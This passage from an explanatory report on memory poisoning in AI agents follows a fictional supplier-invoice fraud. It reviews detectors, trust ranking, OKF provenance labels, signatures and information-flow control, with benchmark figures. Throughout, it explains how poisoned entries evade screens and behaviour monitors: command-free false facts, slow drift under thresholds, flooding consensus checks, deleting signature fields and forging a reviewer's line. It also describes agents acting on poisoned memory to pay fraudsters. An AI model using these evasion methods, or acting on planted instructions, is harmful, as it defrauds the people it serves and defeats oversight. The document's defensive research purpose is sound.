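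Missing records make it hard to trace harm to its source. Schneider gives the example of an agent that stores summaries of emails for several weeks without recording their origin. If the agent then starts to behave wrongly, its owner may never find out which email caused it. Amazon's platform can log every prompt and reply and the agent's use of its memory, but an owner who deletes the logs after 30 days can't investigate a six-month-old entry. Ordinary security tools may not help either, since the attack can work without malware or a stolen password.

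A simple calculation shows how little the absence of confirmed cases proves. If each real attack has a chance d of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that none of N attacks becomes public is

(1 − d)ᴺ

Nobody knows d, the chance that any one attack is discovered. If it were 1%, the probability that every attack stayed hidden would be about 37% for a hundred attacks and about 5% for three hundred. The lack of reported attacks is therefore some evidence against there having been thousands, but hardly any against a few dozen.

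Findings also depend on where people look. Microsoft could count the marketing prompts because they are written out in links, which its researchers could search for in email. That search would have missed the same prompt in a PDF or in the text of a web page.

Demonstrations overstate the risk, because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked. Rehberger, unusually, reports that a web page at first failed to write to ChatGPT's memory, but other researchers may have given up on a product after repeated failures and published nothing. Researchers also choose the set-up, as Unit 42 did when it left Amazon's filter off. Successful demonstrations show which products researchers have managed to attack, but not how often an attack on an ordinary user would work.

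Even if a fraud is discovered, it might not be recorded as memory poisoning. If the manufacturer pays a fraudster instead of Tarn Fixings, the real supplier will eventually ask for its money, and the police will probably record an ordinary invoice fraud. To discover the poisoning, somebody would have to ask why the assistant sent an email when the company's rule requires a phone call, and then trace the cause through the wiki page to a PDF that arrived in March.

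## Can poisoned entries be detected?

The manufacturer could have screened the Tarn Fixings paragraph when its assistant saved it in March, or when the assistant opened the page in June. Screening in March would keep poison out of the store. Screening in June would also cover entries that were already there, and the detector could take the current request into account. There are five main kinds of detector:

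| Kind of detector | What it responds to | Likely result for the email procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Wording typical of commands to a model | Misses it, because it contains no command |
| Second model as judge | Whatever that model finds harmful or odd | May catch it in the PDF, where a supplier describes its customer's own procedure |
| Risk score | An unknown source, a new contact, a sensitive subject | Scores it highly, along with many honest changes |
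| Comparison with other entries | Disagreement | Catches it only if the company's payment rules are among those entries |
| Behaviour monitor | Unusual actions, or gradual change over several sessions | Probably misses it, because the assistant emails and pays suppliers all the time |

A second model can check search results as well as new entries. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 cleans the entries that a search returns and then passes them to the agent.

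### Why a search for commands misses a false fact

"Confirm new bank details by email" is true at some companies and false at others. A detector that reads only that sentence will flag it with the same probability in both cases, so it can't catch more of the false entries without rejecting the same share of identically worded true ones. Dash and colleagues saw this effect in practice when injection defences did worse on attacks without recognisable commands.

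Many lies are easier to detect because they contain something implausible or come from a source that is in no position to know. But a judge can use these clues only while they are still attached to the claim, and *MemLineage* (2026) points out that an agent's summary of hostile text can't be told from a harmless summary by content alone.

### A benchmark with 360 false facts

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much false facts harm a memory store that has defences. It tested Aegis, an open-source system that Karunanidhi's company develops, on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past chats. The answers were scattered among roughly 50 sessions. Aegis saved each exchange as an entry, about 250 for each question, and retrieved the 15 best matches. Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone.

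For each of 120 questions, a model that knew the true answer made up a false one and wrote three short exchanges that repeated it in the question's wording. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges put the number at 15. The exchanges contained no commands, and Karunanidhi didn't tune them against the search or the screen.

Aegis screens each entry before saving it, but it rejected none of the 360 entries. A planted exchange ranked first for every question. Planted text made up 20% of the retrieved entries, or three out of 15, so the search must have returned every planted exchange. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

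Karunanidhi stresses that the planted entries were only 1.2% of the corpus, which makes the attack sound easier than it was. Each test question had its own store and was targeted by three false entries. An attacker who had to guess what users would ask would do much less damage overall, though perhaps just as much on the questions they guessed correctly.

### How good were the screens?

The Aegis screen has four stages. It checks the entry's length and format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules for spotting commands, and has a language model judge entries that arrive from untrusted sources or look suspicious. Karunanidhi compared versions of this screen with other detectors on ordinary injection attacks and harmless text. These are the main results:

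| Screen | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless text with suspicious words flagged | Harmless memory entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
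| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0% |

The DeBERTa classifier flagged two in five harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks. If it screened entries to a store, it might reject many true notes about the owner's security rules.

The abstract of *Utility Under Attack* says the Aegis screen caught 83.2% of indirect injections and flagged only 1.5% of the harmless text with suspicious words. Those figures come from two different versions of the screen, and the version that caught 83.2% flagged 3.5% of that harmless text. Haiku on its own caught more injections than the full Aegis screen, which includes Haiku, with about as many false alarms. Every indirect injection that the first three stages caught set off the search for passwords and other secrets, and the rules for spotting commands caught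 none.

Aegis caught none of the 360 false facts, and no other detector was tested on them. Karunanidhi argues that the others would fail too, because recognising a false answer requires having the true one. That seems right for the playlists, since nothing in the exchange indicates the true number. A false claim about company procedure could give a good judge more clues.

### Ranking trusted entries higher

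Aegis has a second defence, which acts at retrieval. It gives each entry a trust value according to how the entry arrived: 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for web pages and the output of tools. Leaving out some other terms, an entry's score is

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where wₛ and wₜ are weights that the developer chooses. An entry from the user's conversations therefore stays ahead of an outside entry as long as the outside entry's lead in similarity is less than

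0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

This margin is 0.175 with the weights that Aegis shipped (wₜ = 0.15, wₛ = 0.60). The planted exchanges led by 0.32 because they copied the wording of the questions. The defence made no measurable difference, and accuracy was 31.7%. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%.

In that test, the planted entries were the only ones with a trust value of 0, so the label amounted to an answer key. Karunanidhi ran two more tests without this advantage:

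| What came from untrusted sources | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with wₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted entries | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The planted entries and many harmless ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The entries with the true answers (nothing planted) | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% figure overstates how well the defence works. None of the harmless outside entries contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. In the last test, the ranking kept every entry with a true answer out of the results for all 120 questions. The model mostly declined to answer, which is better than making something up, but the memory was useless. An attacker could exploit this by routing true information through an untrusted source.

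The heavier weight also didn't fully block the attack. Planted text still made up 8.8% of the retrieved entries in the first test, whereas harmless outside text disappeared completely in the second. This is probably because the attacker wrote the planted text to resemble the question, which honest writers had no reason to do.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, while reserving some space for those sources, but hasn't built this. A limit would stop untrusted text from crowding out everything else. It wouldn't help much where a false entry is the only one on its subject, as on the Tarn Fixings page.

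### Adding up warning signs

Faizan, whose simulated travel assistant drew press attention to Forcepoint, proposes giving each new memory a risk score. The score rises by 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 for a contact or company that the organisation hasn't dealt with before, 40 for contradicting an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payments. The source's reputation also affects the score. The system can reject a high-scoring entry, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

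The email procedure would get 30 points for the unfamiliar address and 20 for concerning payments. If the company's phone rule is in the same memory, the contradiction adds another 40, for a total of 90. If Tarn Fixings really does change its bank and names a new contact for invoices, the entry recording this would also get 90, because it has an unfamiliar contact, contradicts an older entry and concerns payments. Someone still has to check which of the important changes flagged by the score are true.

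The sample code uses a cruder version. It gives 25 points for each of four kinds of wording and another 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory. The agent refuses to rely on anything that reaches 50. An unconfirmed note that the user's booking is for two people would reach 50, because "booking" is on the list of suspicious words. Faizan reports no detection rate. Having a model assign the score may not help. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, 54 poisoned entries got perfect trust scores.

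### Comparing entries with one another

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, cite an earlier benchmark in which model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries. They blame the habit of judging entries one at a time. Their example is a memory that advises the agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems harmless until a phishing email arrives. A-MemGuard therefore checks entries against each other when a request comes in:

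1. The search returns several related entries, normally four.
2. For each entry, the model works out separately how it would handle the request with that entry as a guide.
3. The system compares these lines of reasoning and drops any entry whose reasoning differs too much from the rest.
4. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". If the agent's final plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider.

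The headline cut of more than 95% in attack success refers to how often the poisoned entry still got through retrieval in tests of AgentPoison on a hospital agent. That rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 2.1%. The share of attacks that worked from start to finish fell from 100% to between 6.4% and 36.2%, depending on the model and search method. On general-knowledge questions, this share fell by only 11% to 36% of its original value.

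Even so, A-MemGuard did much better than using a model to judge the retrieved entries. With the model as judge, the hospital attacks still succeeded every time in three of the four set-ups and 72.3% of the time in the fourth. A-MemGuard cut the success rate of a version of MINJA from about 67% to about 25%, while with the judge the rate was 57% to 60%.

The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary hospital questions in three of the four set-ups, by as much as 11.7 points. All of these tests used GPT-4o-mini or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which are weak by current standards.

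Wei and colleagues assume that most entries are honest, and their method needs several entries on the same subject. In one set-up, the attack worked 42.1% of the time when the search returned two entries and 4.3% when it returned eight. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check when there is only one entry, because there is nothing to compare it with. The manufacturer's wiki has one page per supplier, so the check would often be impossible there.

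*Before It Persists* describes a system that can store an observation as evidence immediately, but treats it as a belief only once it has enough independent support and no conflict with other entries. This would at least stop a fraudster from gaining support by repeating the email procedure in a covering letter, if the system recognises that both documents have the same author. But a new supplier's true delivery terms may also have only one source, so the system would have to wait for confirmation before treating them as a belief.

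### Watching the agent over time

Some detectors monitor the agent's behaviour instead of the entries. In an article in Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes working with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary to study 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers (which do nothing until a certain cue appears) and slow drift (in which behaviour changes gradually).

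Checks of individual steps could miss the backdoor and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. A backdoor doesn't change the agent's behaviour until its cue arrives, so a behaviour monitor can't detect it before then. Slow drift can stay below any limit on sudden change. If a monitor allows a change of up to 5 points between sessions, a drift of 2 points per session never triggers it, although the agent is 40 points from its starting position after 20 sessions. Comparing each session with a fixed starting point would catch this drift, but it would also flag an agent that had properly adapted to its user.

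Some attacks also appeared to worsen at one stage and ease at the next before they took full effect. An owner who saw the agent's behaviour return to normal might close an investigation too early. The article supports testing agents over many sessions, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how well such tests work.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that checking one session at a time fails because the write that plants the poison and the read that uses it both look ordinary, and no single session contains evidence of both. A detector has to link the two, which requires keeping records for at least as long as the memory lasts.

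The order of an agent's actions can also reveal an attack. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that successful attacks had to make the agent consult its memory just before sending an email. This pattern can be detected only where consulting memory is a visible step, which it isn't when Claude Code automatically loads its main notes. The pattern would also be a poor signal for the purchasing assistant, which consults its wiki before nearly everything it does.

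Once an agent's behaviour has changed, the owner needs to know which entry is responsible. The obvious method is to remove one retrieved entry at a time and rerun the task, but *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that K entries require K full reruns. Aegis retrieves 15 entries, so each suspicious task would need 15 reruns. *DriftGuard* proposes a detector that estimates each entry's contribution while the agent is in use.

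### Attackers who know the defence

A detector that works on existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. A-MemGuard relies on most entries being honest, so an attacker can try to outnumber them. Karamchandani and colleagues report that A-MemGuard stops attacks with few planted entries but fails when the attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other. The attacker may not need many. If the search returns four entries, three that agree are a majority, and Karunanidhi planted three for each question.

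In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks leave a pattern in the entries' metadata, which can include who wrote each entry and when. Checking for this pattern should make it harder to plant many entries at once, but it would not catch a single poisoned PDF from a real supplier.

Attackers can also exploit a defence that learns. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) attacks a system that writes a new security rule after each harmful episode. The attacker stages a real attack, and the system writes a rule that blocks it but also blocks the agent's legitimate work long afterwards. A-MemGuard's stored lessons might have a similar weakness.

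Researchers have tested few detectors against attackers who adapt to them. Wei and colleagues included attackers who tune their entries to the search, which is different from tuning them to pass the comparison. Karunanidhi planned a test with an adapting attacker but didn't finish it in time, so the results for Aegis probably overstate its performance. Adapting the attack can make a large difference, as it did when Pulipaka and colleagues tuned theirs against improved instructions.

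### How many alarms are false?

Most entries in most stores are presumably honest, and this limits even a good detector. Say that one entry in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 95% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a store of 10,000 entries, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 99.99 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for each true one. The chance that a flagged entry is really poisoned is

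(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, finding one poisoned entry takes about three and a half hours. The reviewer will also approve about a hundred entries for each one they should reject, and may soon start approving everything.

Nobody knows the share of poisoned entries. The experts in IT Pro don't think attackers use the technique widely yet, so the share may well be below one in 10,000 for most owners. If it were one in 100,000, there would be over a thousand false alarms for each true alarm.

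Catching the last 5% of poisoned entries would hardly change the ratio of false alarms to true ones, so it is better to reduce false alarms. One way is to flag an entry only when two detectors agree. If each had the rates above and they made mistakes independently, they would raise only about 1.1 false alarms for each true one and still catch 90% of the poisoned entries. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Requiring agreement also doesn't help catch false facts that neither detector can recognise.

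*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a check on retrieved memories that caught 97.0% and 98.4% of risky cases in two tests. Those are good results, but an owner also needs the false alarm rate to know how much work the check would create. Aegis refused 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges, or 0.09%, because they seemed to contain passwords. Even that low rate would produce about nine false alarms for each true one if Aegis caught 95% of the poison. In fact, it caught none of the false facts.

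Owners can also have people review only the entries where false information would do serious harm. If one in a hundred payment-instruction changes drawn from outside documents is poisoned, the same detector raises about one false alarm for each poisoned change it catches. A company with few such changes could skip the detector and have someone read them all.

The reviewer should see the new sentence alongside the old version of the page, the document the change was based on and the company's relevant rule. In March, that would have meant showing someone in accounts the Tarn Fixings PDF next to the rule about phoning the supplier.

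## What do provenance labels and signatures prove?

When the purchasing assistant opens the Tarn Fixings page in June, nothing in the payment line shows that it came from a supplier. Version 0.2 of OKF, which Google released on 24 July 2026, has optional header fields for this kind of information. McVeety and Hormati want these fields to let a reader decide whether a page is relevant and trustworthy before using tokens to read its text.

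### The fields

If the assistant filled in the fields honestly, the supplier's page might look like this:

```
---
type: Supplier
generated: { by: purchasing_assistant/2.1, at: 2027-03-12T10:15:00Z }
sources:
  - id: tarn-terms
    resource: /sources/tarn-terms-march.pdf
    author: Tarn Fixings
    last_modified: 2027-03-11T16:40:00Z
status: stable
stale_after: 2028-03-12T00:00:00Z
---

# Tarn Fixings

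Payments: confirm new bank details by email.[^tarn-terms]

[^tarn-terms]: Updated terms from Tarn Fixings
```

- `sources` lists the material behind the page. Each entry needs a location, which can be a web address, a file in the bundle or a description such as "all queries in project X". It can also give the source's author, how often people use it and when it last changed. A footnote ties a single claim to a single source.
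- `generated` records who or what produced the current text, and when the text last changed in a meaningful way.
- `verified` lists checks of the page against its sources or against the thing it describes. Each entry has a name and a date. The page above has no such entry.
- `status` can be draft, stable or deprecated. A page without this field counts as stable.
- `stale_after` is the date from which readers should treat the page as out of date. Ordinary software can compare it with today's date.

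The footnote is the most useful part of this page because it shows that a statement about the manufacturer's own procedure is based on a supplier's document. An agent still has to read the footnote and recognize why that source is odd.

The fields can also be wrong without any dishonesty. The header of the Enola wiki's page *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* lists a Gemini agent as the writer, the version 0.2 specification as the source, and 1 July 2026 as the date the specification last changed. But version 0.2 came out on 24 July, and the independent review of the same title reports a change to the specification's date rules on 21 August, four days before the agent wrote the page. The header's date is almost certainly wrong, but someone who read only the header would have no reason to doubt it.

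### Why the format has no trust score

OKF stores these signals and leaves each reader to turn them into a score. McVeety and Hormati argue that a score is subjective, doesn't transfer between readers and goes out of date as soon as someone writes it down. This is sensible, since a bookkeeping firm that makes payments should probably be stricter about the Tarn Fixings page than a buyer who only wants delivery times.

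The signals don't necessarily identify true information, though. McVeety and Hormati expect readers to trust a heavily used, recently updated source with an authoritative author more than an anonymous one. The fraudster's PDF is new and has a named author, while the company's rule about phoning suppliers may be years old. Someone who can edit the header can also fake the usage count. A reader that relies too heavily on origin can also miss true information, as happened when Karunanidhi's ranking pushed correct answers from untrusted sources out of the results.

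### Three tiers of trust

Readers can sort pages into three tiers, using only the `verified` field:

| Tier | What `verified` contains |
|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing |
| Machine-confirmed | Only entries from agents or automated processes |
| Human-reviewed | At least one entry with a name that starts with "human:" |

The label depends on who checked the page, not who wrote it. In an example from docs.rs, a person in finance wrote a mileage calculator, but it is labeled "machine-confirmed" because a nightly program checked it. A Gemini agent wrote a travel policy, which is labeled "human-reviewed" because someone in HR checked it.

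McVeety and Hormati call the tiers "advisory signals, not access control". The format itself doesn't stop an agent from acting on an unverified page. A developer can still build a dashboard for executives that shows only human-reviewed figures. Google's sample bundle includes a revenue definition that would pass such a filter because a finance executive verified it.

### Forging a review

Anyone who can edit the file can move it into the highest tier by adding two lines to the header:

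```
verified:
  - { by: human:priya, at: 2027-03-13T09:00:00Z }
```

Suppose Priya works in the manufacturer's accounts department and has never seen the page. Software that follows the format will still class the page as human-reviewed. A code example in *okf-core*, the library behind the docs.rs toolkit, shows that a typed line of this kind is enough to produce that result. The library is working correctly, because the tier depends on the text of the name.

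Version 0.2 appears to have nothing that binds the name to a person. The Enola wiki describes OKF's identifiers as conventions for writing text, with no central registry. PPC Land pointed out that the format has no authentication. The additions in version 0.3 don't seem to change this.

Someone with write access could also mark the company's payment rules as deprecated. An agent that skips deprecated pages would then never see the rule about phoning the supplier.

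A fraudster who can only send a PDF can't edit the header, but they could claim in the PDF that Priya had approved the new terms, and the assistant might record that as a verification. A company can prevent this by letting only separate software write the `verified` field, based on who has logged in.

If the bundle is in a git repository, an owner can also check whether Priya's own account saved the line. A firm that receives only an archive of the files can't check this. The docs.rs toolkit compares two versions and lists every page whose tier has changed, so someone could ask Priya about each new review.

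Google's catalogue authenticates the account that pushes a page, but not the page's reviewer. PPC Land's *Google turns a 9-concept OKF bundle into 17 access-controlled catalog entries* reports that the automatic push runs under a service account. The push therefore shows that an authorised job delivered the page, but not that Priya made the entry in `verified`.

### Genuine reviews of the wrong text

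A real review can also mislead readers if the page changes afterward. Priya might have checked the Tarn Fixings page in February, when it was correct. If the assistant rewrote the payment line in March and left her entry in place, the page would stay in the human-reviewed tier, because the tier depends on her name and not on which text she read. Readers can catch this by checking whether the date in `generated` is later than the last human review, which would mean nobody has reviewed the current text.

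Merging pages could cause a similar problem. The docs.rs toolkit has a command that combines two pages, along with their sources and verification entries. If Priya had checked one page and nobody had checked the other, her entry would seem to cover both.

The reviewer might also check the page against the wrong document. The payment line matches the PDF, so if she compares only those two, she can confirm a false procedure in good faith. A `verified` entry records who checked the page and when, but has no standard place for what they compared it with. specification.website advises publishers to leave out provenance they can't support, which is better than putting one reviewer's name on everything.

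### Attested computation

An agent that needs a revenue figure might improvise a database query and get a plausible but wrong number. Version 0.2 therefore adds a kind of page called an Attested Computation, which contains an approved way to calculate something. With a database query, it works like this:

1. The page gives the query and a list of named parameters. The agent may supply values for the parameters but must not change the query.
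2. The reader's software runs the query and receives a receipt, which contains a job number, the query that actually ran and the result.
3. A program called the attester compares that query with the approved one. In Google's sample it ignores comments and spacing, but a different table, an added filter or a missing join makes the check fail. It also checks that the displayed figure matches the receipt.
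4. If the check fails, the software doesn't display the figure.

The attester is ordinary code with no language model in it, so it doesn't follow instructions hidden in a document. Its attestation is therefore much stronger evidence than a line in a header, but it shows only that the figure came from the approved query with the stated parameters.

The approved query may itself be wrong. McVeety and Hormati point out that an outdated definition can still pass attestation, which checks every run. They therefore keep attestation separate from verification, an occasional check of the definition against company policy. Neither check would reveal a false invoice in the database.

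The attester has to check that the parameters are allowed, as well as that the approved code ran. In the mileage calculator from docs.rs, the agent supplies the distance and may also replace the default rate of 0.67 per mile. The same approved code gives 67.00 for a 100-mile journey at the default rate and 76.00 at a rate of 0.76.

The attester can be a file in the same bundle as the query, and someone who can rewrite both could make them agree. A recipient who doesn't fully trust the sender should therefore keep its own copies of the attester and the approved query. The recipient also has to run the check itself. According to PPC Land, neither the receipt nor the verdict goes back into the bundle, so neither is attached to a figure that an agent later copies into a monthly note.

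Attestation can't show that suppliers' bank details need an email check, because that claim isn't the result of a calculation. But the manufacturer could require the assistant to fetch the supplier's phone number from the accounts system with a fixed query, and an attester could confirm that the number came from there and not from the PDF. Someone would still have to call the supplier to check the bank details.

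### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single letter gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same one. A reader can therefore use a hash to detect changes, as long as the hash arrived by a safe route. If it is stored next to the file, whoever changes the file can replace the hash too.

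A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The issuer keeps one key private and gives the other, the public key, to readers. If m is the page, s the signature, and the two keys are k_private and k_public, then:

s = Sign(k_private, m)

Verify(k_public, m, s) = valid or invalid

A valid result means that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It carries no information about whether the text is true.

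Suppose that Tarn Fixings signs its PDFs, that the manufacturer signs its wiki pages, and that each recipient checks. The results would depend on how the false payment line arose:

| How the false line arose | Signature on the PDF | Signature on the wiki page |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster altered the PDF on its way to the manufacturer | Invalid | Valid, if the assistant used the PDF anyway |
| A clerk at Tarn Fixings copied the wrong terms into the PDF | Valid | Valid |
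| The assistant garbled a correct PDF | Valid | Valid |
| Someone altered the page on its way to the bookkeeping firm | Valid | Invalid |

Signatures therefore catch changes made after signing. They would have stopped the fraudster who altered the PDF in transit, as long as the assistant rejected files with invalid signatures. But a manufacturer that has already accepted the false procedure will sign it along with the rest of the page.

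What the signature covers also matters. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing AI models, which consist of many files. The signer lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list. If a bundle were signed this way, checking it against the list would reveal that somebody had removed the page with the payment rules. If each page had only its own signature, the remaining pages would all still pass. Neither method helps if the manufacturer leaves that page out before signing.

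### Signing layers for OKF

Outside developers have built signing tools for OKF, which has none of its own. Lemma, a company that builds verification tools, announced one in *From readable knowledge to verifiable knowledge* within days of the format's release in June, and calls it the first implementation to add provenance to OKF. The later review *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* also lists a tool called signed-okf.

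Lemma's tool adds a field to each page's header containing a SHA-256 hash of the text and a signature that covers both header and text. Changing the title, for example, therefore invalidates the signature. A reader's tool reports each page as verified, unverified or failed. OKF needs no change because the format already requires readers to tolerate unknown fields.

That tolerance also lets an attacker easily bypass the signature by changing the page and deleting the signature field. The result is an ordinary unsigned page, which Lemma's tool should report as unverified but other software will accept. The bookkeeping firm is protected only if it requires a signature on every page from this client.

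A signature also doesn't show that a page is current. If the manufacturer corrects the payment line in July, the June version still has a valid signature, and someone could resend it. Lemma listed signature revocation among its future plans. Until that is available, recipients need another way to check which version is current.

The manufacturer's signature over the header would show that the manufacturer issued a page with Priya's name on it, but not that the review is genuine. To show that she approved the page, Priya would have to sign that version with her own key, and the reader would need to know that the key is hers.

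Lemma also offers condition proofs, which show that a page meets some condition without disclosing the data behind it. Its first example is a proof that a page contains no personal data. This could be useful when organisations share sensitive material, but each proof covers only the condition written into it. Before a proof could cover the rule that suppliers don't decide how their customers check bank details, someone would have to write that rule precisely enough for a program to test.

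### Trust between organisations

A signature is useful to the bookkeeping firm only if the firm knows whose key made it. The documentation of Fossil, a version-control system, summarizes this problem as "signing is easy, verifying is hard" and calls it a serious obstacle in practice.

Lemma supports two kinds of identifier for the signer. A did:web identifier links the key to a website, so the firm can check that whoever controls the manufacturer's domain published the key. A did:key identifier is the key itself in another form and has no link to any organisation. Lemma stresses that its checks need no network connection, but the fully offline run it describes uses did:key. With did:key, the firm would have to get the key from the manufacturer some other way, such as at a meeting.

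Two companies that already work together can exchange keys when they sign their contract and agree on who reviews what. Trust is much harder to establish for an agent that finds a stranger's bundle on the web, because a valid signature may show only that the same stranger wrote every page.

Labels also lose meaning outside the company that wrote them. People at the manufacturer know who `human:priya` is and how carefully she checks, but people at the bookkeeping firm don't. The firm may also have its own Priya, so if it merged the two bundles, the same label could refer to two people.

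Even when the firm knows who signed a page, it has to decide which subjects to trust that signer on. The manufacturer is the right authority on its own payment rules but not on Tarn Fixings' bank account, yet its signature is equally valid on both pages. The firm could accept each signer only on particular subjects, but it would need rules for that, which a valid signature doesn't provide. It is also an open question how much of this should be set by a file format and how much by agreements between organisations.

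### The proposal to treat bundles as untrusted

In June 2026, pull request 58 proposed adding a section on trust and safety to the OKF specification. It said that readers should treat a bundle's contents as untrusted data and that the format has no built-in guarantee of authenticity. The proposal described all its changes as clarifications that would not make any valid bundle invalid.

It is unclear whether Google accepted the proposed rule. PPC Land's August account of version 0.2 doesn't mention it and still describes bundles as text that agents read and act on. Later summaries also disagree about a smaller change from the same proposal, which would have let a bundle contain a README file without the usual header. The Enola wiki says such a file needs no header, while the review *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* says it does.

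Another format for sharing knowledge does have such a rule. limecloud's *Security model* requires software to treat knowledge packs as data. It also recommends holding back packs from untrusted workspaces and never running a pack's scripts automatically. Its list of threats includes unreviewed claims that become authoritative, as the Tarn Fixings paragraph did.

OKF should have such a rule, if only because it would make clear that the developer of the reading agent is responsible for the precautions. The rule wouldn't be enough by itself, because some of Dash and colleagues' attacks worked despite a similar warning. An agent could also treat the email procedure purely as data but still believe it and pay the fraudster.

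## How can a store be built to limit damage and repaired afterwards?

No detector or signature would reliably have kept the email procedure off the Tarn Fixings page. Some designs therefore assume that false entries will get in, and limit what those entries can do. An agent may use text from outside as information, but that text should never determine what the agent does, however often a model has summarised it. Under this rule, the purchasing assistant could still tell a colleague what the supplier's PDF contains, but it couldn't make a payment that depended on the PDF.

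### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow tracking enforces such a rule by attaching a label to every piece of text and carrying it along. The idea dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to agents at Microsoft. In its simplest form, text is either trusted or untrusted:

1. The tool that fetches a text labels it. A search of the company's own database might return trusted text, while a web search returns untrusted text.
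2. When a model writes something new, the output takes the lowest trust level of anything in its context window, because nobody can tell exactly which parts the model used.
3. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, ordinary code checks the labels. It refuses if the decision to act, or one of the details, depends on untrusted text.

If 0 stands for trusted and 1 for untrusted, the second step is

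label(output) = max(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ))

The PDF from Tarn Fixings gets a label of 1. The assistant writes the supplier's page from the PDF and some older documents, so the page also gets a 1, as do the index line and the April table. Adding trusted text does not return a label to 0.

A label can also list everyone who could have written part of a text. A company could then trust what a supplier writes about delivery times but not what it writes about the company's payment rules.

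In the simple version, one untrusted email in the context window blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session. To avoid this, Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the next action. The planner sees only a name that stands for the text, and it can pass that name to a tool without reading the text. If the task requires reading the text, a separate "quarantined" model with no tools reads it. The system can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, which may be wrong but can hardly carry an instruction.

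The test used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workplaces. The task columns show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
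| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zero counts of successful attacks depend on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, and a company wouldn't have that information. They also excluded a few attacks that the benchmark had misjudged as successful or that broke no policy.

The lost tasks matter just as much. Some were lost because GPT-4o mixed up the names, and switching to o1, a newer model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably do better still. But many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A purchasing assistant gets many such tasks.

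CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the plan from the data more fully. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes the whole plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools handles the untrusted text. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. Hostile text can change a value, such as a recipient's address, but the interpreter can block its use. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the Dual LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

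CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexible features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs, and recommends a stricter language.

### Keeping the label in memory

CaMeL and FIDES protect one session at a time. If the assistant saves a summary in March without its label, the June session starts with text that looks clean. *MemLineage* describes a memory store that keeps the label. Each entry records its "parents", the earlier entries that were in the context window when the model wrote it, and a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much each parent contributed. An entry c then inherits the worst label among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

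trust(c) = max trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

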